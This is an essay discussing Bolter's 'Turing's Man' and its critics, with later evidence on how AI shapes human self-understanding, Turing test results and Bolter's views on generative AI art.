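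The history is more useful as a warning about how audiences respond to artificial beings. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk of 1769 beat most of its opponents for decades. It supposedly ran on clockwork, but a man hidden in the cabinet moved the pieces. Perkowitz concludes that people are willing to fill in what artificial beings lack. The duck's admirers did much the same when they saw it swallow grain and pass what looked like droppings.

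Literally making a human being by artificial means is a job for biologists. Reviewing Bolter's book in The New York Review of Books, A. J. Ayer remarked that a child who emerged from a test tube would be an artifact too, and need not differ from anyone else as an adult. *Artificial Men* likewise connects the homunculus with modern debates about cloning. In his essay, Bolter instead wrote that the real "homunculi" created by the computer were the programmers, computer architects and AI specialists themselves, not the chess programs or the programs that answered questions about stories.

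## How building thinking machines changes the idea of a human being

Bolter's remark that the real homunculi were the programmers fits an argument in the introduction to his book. He writes there, in a sentence Knox quotes, that "by making a machine think as a man, man recreates himself" and comes to define himself as a machine. Programmers who want a machine to think must first describe thinking as something a machine can do. If they accept that description, it applies to their own minds too. They can accept it before anyone runs the program, so the program doesn't have to work. Bolter says that the computer is redefining man by "promising (or threatening) to replace" him, and it can do this without ever actually replacing him.

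The argument has a logical gap. A person can describe thinking as a procedure to build something useful and still believe that the description leaves out most of thinking. Bolter fills the gap with a psychological claim about how people respond to computers, which evidence can support or undermine. A program can land the space shuttle without the pilot's help, and in his *Daedalus* essay Bolter says that this independence makes the comparison with people "almost irresistible" to millions of programmers. They wonder whether the machine is partly human, or whether human nature is itself mechanical.

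The danger Bolter has in mind is to people's understanding of themselves. Ziman quotes him as saying that the issue is "whether humans can and will take on the qualities of digital computers". In a longer version of the sentence on the website of the art exhibition documenta, Bolter calls this the "fundamental promise and threat of the computer age". Machines could change people in this way without ever escaping human control.

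### Metaphors and models

Bolter argued that AI depends on "a technological metaphor rather than a scientific model", although AI researchers in 1984 said that their programs were scientific models of thought. A physicist's model is a set of equations that physicists can explore with pencil and paper. They may compare an electric current to water in a pipe, but only to help explain the equations. They may also find that their equations are too complicated for a computer. AI researchers never have this problem, because they start with the computer in mind and count only a step-by-step procedure as an explanation. Bolter thought that their theories were unconvincing without the machine. He wrote that nothing is duller than reading a description of an AI program, although watching one run is fascinating, mistakes included.

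Ziman thought that scientists who use computers are also bound to choose models that are easy to compute, and to picture nature in those terms. He saw no reason not to explore the theories this might produce. But Bolter's contrast still holds in one respect. A physicist can discover that a theory can't be modelled on a computer, whereas researchers who accept only programs as explanations can never discover that thought is something other than a program.

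### Searle's Chinese room

Bolter turns to the philosopher John Searle to explain the difference between imitating a mind and having one. Searle imagines a program that reads stories in Chinese and answers questions about them in idiomatic Chinese. He then replaces the computer with a person who knows no Chinese but has the program's rules in English. This person looks up the patterns on the paper in the rules and writes new patterns in reply. He answers as well as the program, though much more slowly, without understanding a word. Searle concludes that the program doesn't understand Chinese either, and compares it to a computer simulation of a fire, which nobody expects to burn down the neighbourhood.

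The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all the rules and so become the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle's comparison with fire is less convincing. A simulated fire burns nothing, but a program that simulates a chess player does play chess, so Searle needs a separate reason to think that understanding is more like fire than like chess. Ayer took the opposite view, because he didn't know where to look for a criterion of understanding if passing something like the Turing test was not enough.

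Bolter thought Searle was right by the standards of analytic philosophy, but that this would make little difference to programmers, who count a program as a mind if it acts like one. People who spend their days trying out possible futures on a computer may come to see the real world as "simply one last run of the simulation". As more people worked this way, he thought, supporters of AI might win the debate by ignoring their opponents.

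Researchers writing in Scientific American describe a current form of the problem. They asked language models to judge how reliable news headlines were and to justify their answers. Even when the models agreed with people, the models' justifications drew on patterns in language, such as which words tend to occur together, while people considered external facts and their own experience. This difference is real, although the stated reasons may not reflect how the model or person reached the answer.

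### The mind as a network

Bolter uses shopping to show how AI programmers of his time represented knowledge. The programmer draws a circle on paper, labels it "shopping", and connects it to circles for kinds of shopping, such as food, clothing and cars. Food shopping leads to circles for driving to the grocery store, getting a basket and loading it with vegetables. Driving leads to circles for starting the car and pulling out of the driveway. Since people also drive to the clothing store, several lines meet at the car. An individual's memories of shopping can also have circles. In the computer, each circle becomes a string of bits and each line becomes a pointer, which gives the location of another string.

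A program can work out whether a grocery store sells vegetables by looking for a path through the network from the circle for grocery stores to the circle for vegetables. The vegetable circle contains only a label, and all its meaning comes from its connections. A programmer who wants to represent how a carrot tastes has to add another labeled circle. Feelings can be added the same way, but Bolter says the network leaves out "anything hidden or unverbalized."

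Bolter contrasts AI programming with psychoanalysis, which looks beneath the surface for repressed memories and instincts and never finishes because nobody can bring all the instincts to light. An AI programmer reaches the deepest level almost immediately. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was content with that. He wrote that the content of a theorem seems to become trivial once someone really understands the proof. Bolter replied that the more physicists understand about subatomic particles, the stranger their world becomes.

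Bolter's own theory of defining technologies makes it harder to call this change a loss. He describes the mind in psychoanalysis as a "deep source of instinctual power", which sounds much like a steam engine. If Freud also took his picture of the mind from a machine, the computer only replaces one such picture with another. Bolter's comparison of the computer to an imperfect mirror is a better reason for concern, because the computer magnifies the abilities that look most like information processing and diminishes the rest.

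Today's chatbots are trained networks rather than hand-drawn maps of this kind. A later article in The New York Review of Books traces ChatGPT to another of Turing's ideas, an "unorganised machine" of neuron-like parts that becomes organised through training. Bolter mentions early research of this sort, the nets of neurons that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in the 1940s. He says that the machines based on them were "never more than toys", but this was the approach that eventually worked. Ayer thought the lack of an adequate formal theory of inductive reasoning was a more serious problem than the computer's finite size, yet trained networks generalise from examples without such a theory.

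Trained networks weaken Bolter's argument about depth, because their developers do not fully understand them. Someone who compares their own mind to such a network could reasonably conclude that most of their mind is hidden from them.

### Programmers as philosophers

Bolter called AI "philosophical engineering" and intended the contradiction. Engineers are practical people, but a computer's wires and transistors embody theorems of logic, and the people who program it end up deciding questions about knowledge and meaning. Earlier philosophers had borrowed metaphors from craftsmen and clockmakers but did the philosophy themselves. In 1984 the technologists were starting to do it. They wanted everyone to see the computer as the true reflection of human nature, rather than as one modern machine among many. Bolter called them the real homunculi because working on their programs had made them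 a new kind of person.

Synthetic intelligence, Bolter's alternative, removes one reason for people to describe themselves as machines, since nobody needs a theory of their own mind to use a computer as a tool. But long hours at a computer would still influence people, and Bolter thought they could turn anyone into one of Turing's men. The result, in a phrase that Ayer quotes, would be "the most complete integration of humanity and technology" in Western history.

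Bolter expected Turing's man to be milder than his predecessors. Lehmann-Haupt reports his view that Turing's man lacks Faust's intensity, so the computer age may not produce a Michelangelo or a Goethe, but is perhaps also less likely to produce a Hitler or a Napoleon. Totalitarian leaders had relied on a Faustian commitment of will, and Bolter thought that computer technology might be incompatible with totalitarianism, "at least in its classic form". He thought Turing's man might even lean towards anarchy. Lehmann-Haupt wondered whether this was forced optimism, with good reason, since a government can use computers to watch its citizens even if nobody involved has Faust's intensity.

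### Ayer's and Ziman's replies

The two reviewers understood Bolter's aims differently. Ziman found him scornful of AI and regretful about the older outlook. Ayer thought Bolter sometimes wrote as if people had already become Turing machines, and that he welcomed a closer union of humanity and nature. The *Daedalus* essay is closer to Ziman's reading, since Bolter says AI specialists have "gone too far", although he also rules out completely rejecting the computer metaphor.

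Ayer did not think that being programmed, or being an artifact, disqualified a machine from understanding. People too start with a genetic code, and others teach them a language and how to evaluate information. He found it harder to credit machines with feelings, but pointed out that we judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, which is never proof. If a machine behaved in all the same ways, the only reasons left to deny that it was conscious would be its origin and materials, and he thought neither was good enough. He would treat it as a person "with a peculiar constitution". He considered such a machine logically possible but improbable.

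If people and machines are alike, machines might be capable of more than people assumed, so the likeness alone doesn't show that people are less than they thought. Ayer hoped that a sense of kinship with nature would enlarge human sympathies. Bolter's worry also depends on the machines being shallow, which was true of the shopping network. Ayer also remarked that many people were not Turing's men, and that he was too old to become one.

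Ziman applied Bolter's question to scientists. In 1985 many people thought that learning to use computers early was a good education in scientific method. Ziman suspected that Turing's man was exactly the wrong model for scientists, because they have less need to think like computers as computers get better at scientific thinking. Children who had grown up with computers in schools and amusement arcades used them as extensions of their brains, much as they used bicycles as extensions of their muscles. He thought these children might be freer than any earlier generation to use their imagination.

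### Evidence about how people see themselves

One set of experiments supports Ziman. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers Monin and Santoro gave about 800 people an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. The participants then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI emphasised the differences between humans and machines, giving higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, which people generally think machines lack.

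Other experiments favour Bolter. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that when machines show social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to them and then see real people as less human. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes one of the studies, in which participants who had encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating employees. The effect reversed when robots had extreme abilities unlike anything human.

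These results are compatible, since people seem to think less of human beings when a machine appears to share their emotional life, and to value what is distinctively human when the machine appears different. If so, Bolter's worry becomes more serious as machines become more humanlike. But he expected the change to come from long and close work with computers, and reading one article is a poor test of that. Little is known about how AI may shape people's perceptions of one another, according to *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute project on prolonged use.

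### Bolter's forecasts

In 1984 Bolter wrote that Turing was probably wrong to predict that by 2000 a computer would fool its questioner in about one case in three after five minutes of conversation. Ayer was doubtful too, because the machine would need the resources of an encyclopedia and "a stock of cunning". They were right about the date. *What Next?*, a list of research goals from November 1999, still included fooling the judge 30% of the time, and *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) confirms that nobody managed it by 2000.

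Programs passed Turing's test about 25 years later than he predicted. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants chose it over the real person 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions. Weizenbaum's ELIZA scored 23% and GPT-4o scored 21%, although GPT-4o is far more capable, so the test is a poor measure of general ability.

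*Cultural Competence in Context (2026)* describes a Turing test in Finnish. The researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder, and predicted that judges would do better than chance. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. These results show no sign that the judges could spot the machine, though a sample this small could miss a modest ability to do so.

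*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that such results show success only on a very simple version of the test. It also argues that no machine should score above 50%, since even a perfect imitation would only be as convincing as a real person. This second point is fair for GPT-4.5, which judges chose 73% of the time. They could evidently tell the program and the person apart but were wrong about which was human, and their mistake reflects what they expect a person to sound like.

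Bolter was right to be cautious about the date, but computers now understand speech, read the newspaper and drive cars. In 1984 he complained that many people believed computers could already do these things, when no program could do more than parody them.

Bolter also predicted that AI would become more important as a way of looking at the mind, whether or not its programs succeeded. It has become more important, but because the programs did succeed, nobody can say how far the idea would have spread without them. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that people may now come to believe that human thought works like a large language model. They hear a machine talk like a person and infer that people think like the machine. They may also pick up its vocabulary and describe their own thinking as "prediction" or "pattern completion". This is very close to Bolter's inference, but Capraro separates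 the belief from the older view of the mind as a manipulator of symbols, and thinks that it spreads through fluent conversation rather than through programming. Capraro also says that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is. Bolter expected new metaphors to arrive when another technology displaced the computer, but this one came from the computer itself.

Bolter's prediction that AI would lose its "messianic quality" looked good for a while. He wrote that AI researchers in the 1960s had spoken of creating "a new species for the planet". Jansen, in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, recalls that around 2002 this transcendent vision seemed to be "undergoing a radical deflation". The vision has since come back. Kowalski, in *Power Tools*, traces the drive to build intelligence without a body to a religious impulse, and notes that a carpenter who buys an electric saw has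 no crisis of faith. Esade's *The invisible shift* reports that people now turn to AI for meaning and guidance in life, and asks whether AI is a new god. Bolter said only that the change would come "eventually", so he may still be right, but in 2026 the forecast looks wrong.

### Bolter on generative AI

In *AI Generative Art as Algorithmic Remediation*, Bolter (2023) returned to AI to discuss programs that make images from written descriptions. He now says that neural networks are "far more powerful" than anything from the era of symbolic AI, and that computer scientists "have become theorists of art", much as he had once watched them become philosophers of mind.

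Bolter writes that these programs can be seen as tools for human artists. He connects this view with Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing who wanted computers to augment human intellect, which put him on the same side of the old debate as synthetic intelligence. But Bolter also suggests treating the programs as a medium, one that contributes to making the picture to a degree "perhaps without parallel". The medium depends on what he calls remediation, the reuse of older media in a new one, because developers build the programs from captioned pictures already on the web. One collection has more than five billion pairs of pictures and captions. Bolter, a classicist, tried DALL·E 2 on the shield of Achilles from the *Iliad*. It produced images with some formal features of the shield Homer describes, and one had marks that looked like writing but spelled no recognisable words.

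In the essay, Bolter is more concerned with what people will go on making, and he doesn't return to the claim that people who build thinking machines redefine themselves. He expects the future to lie between the hopes and fears about generative AI, and describes the ultimate threat as "the loss of the arts and crafts as autonomous human activities".
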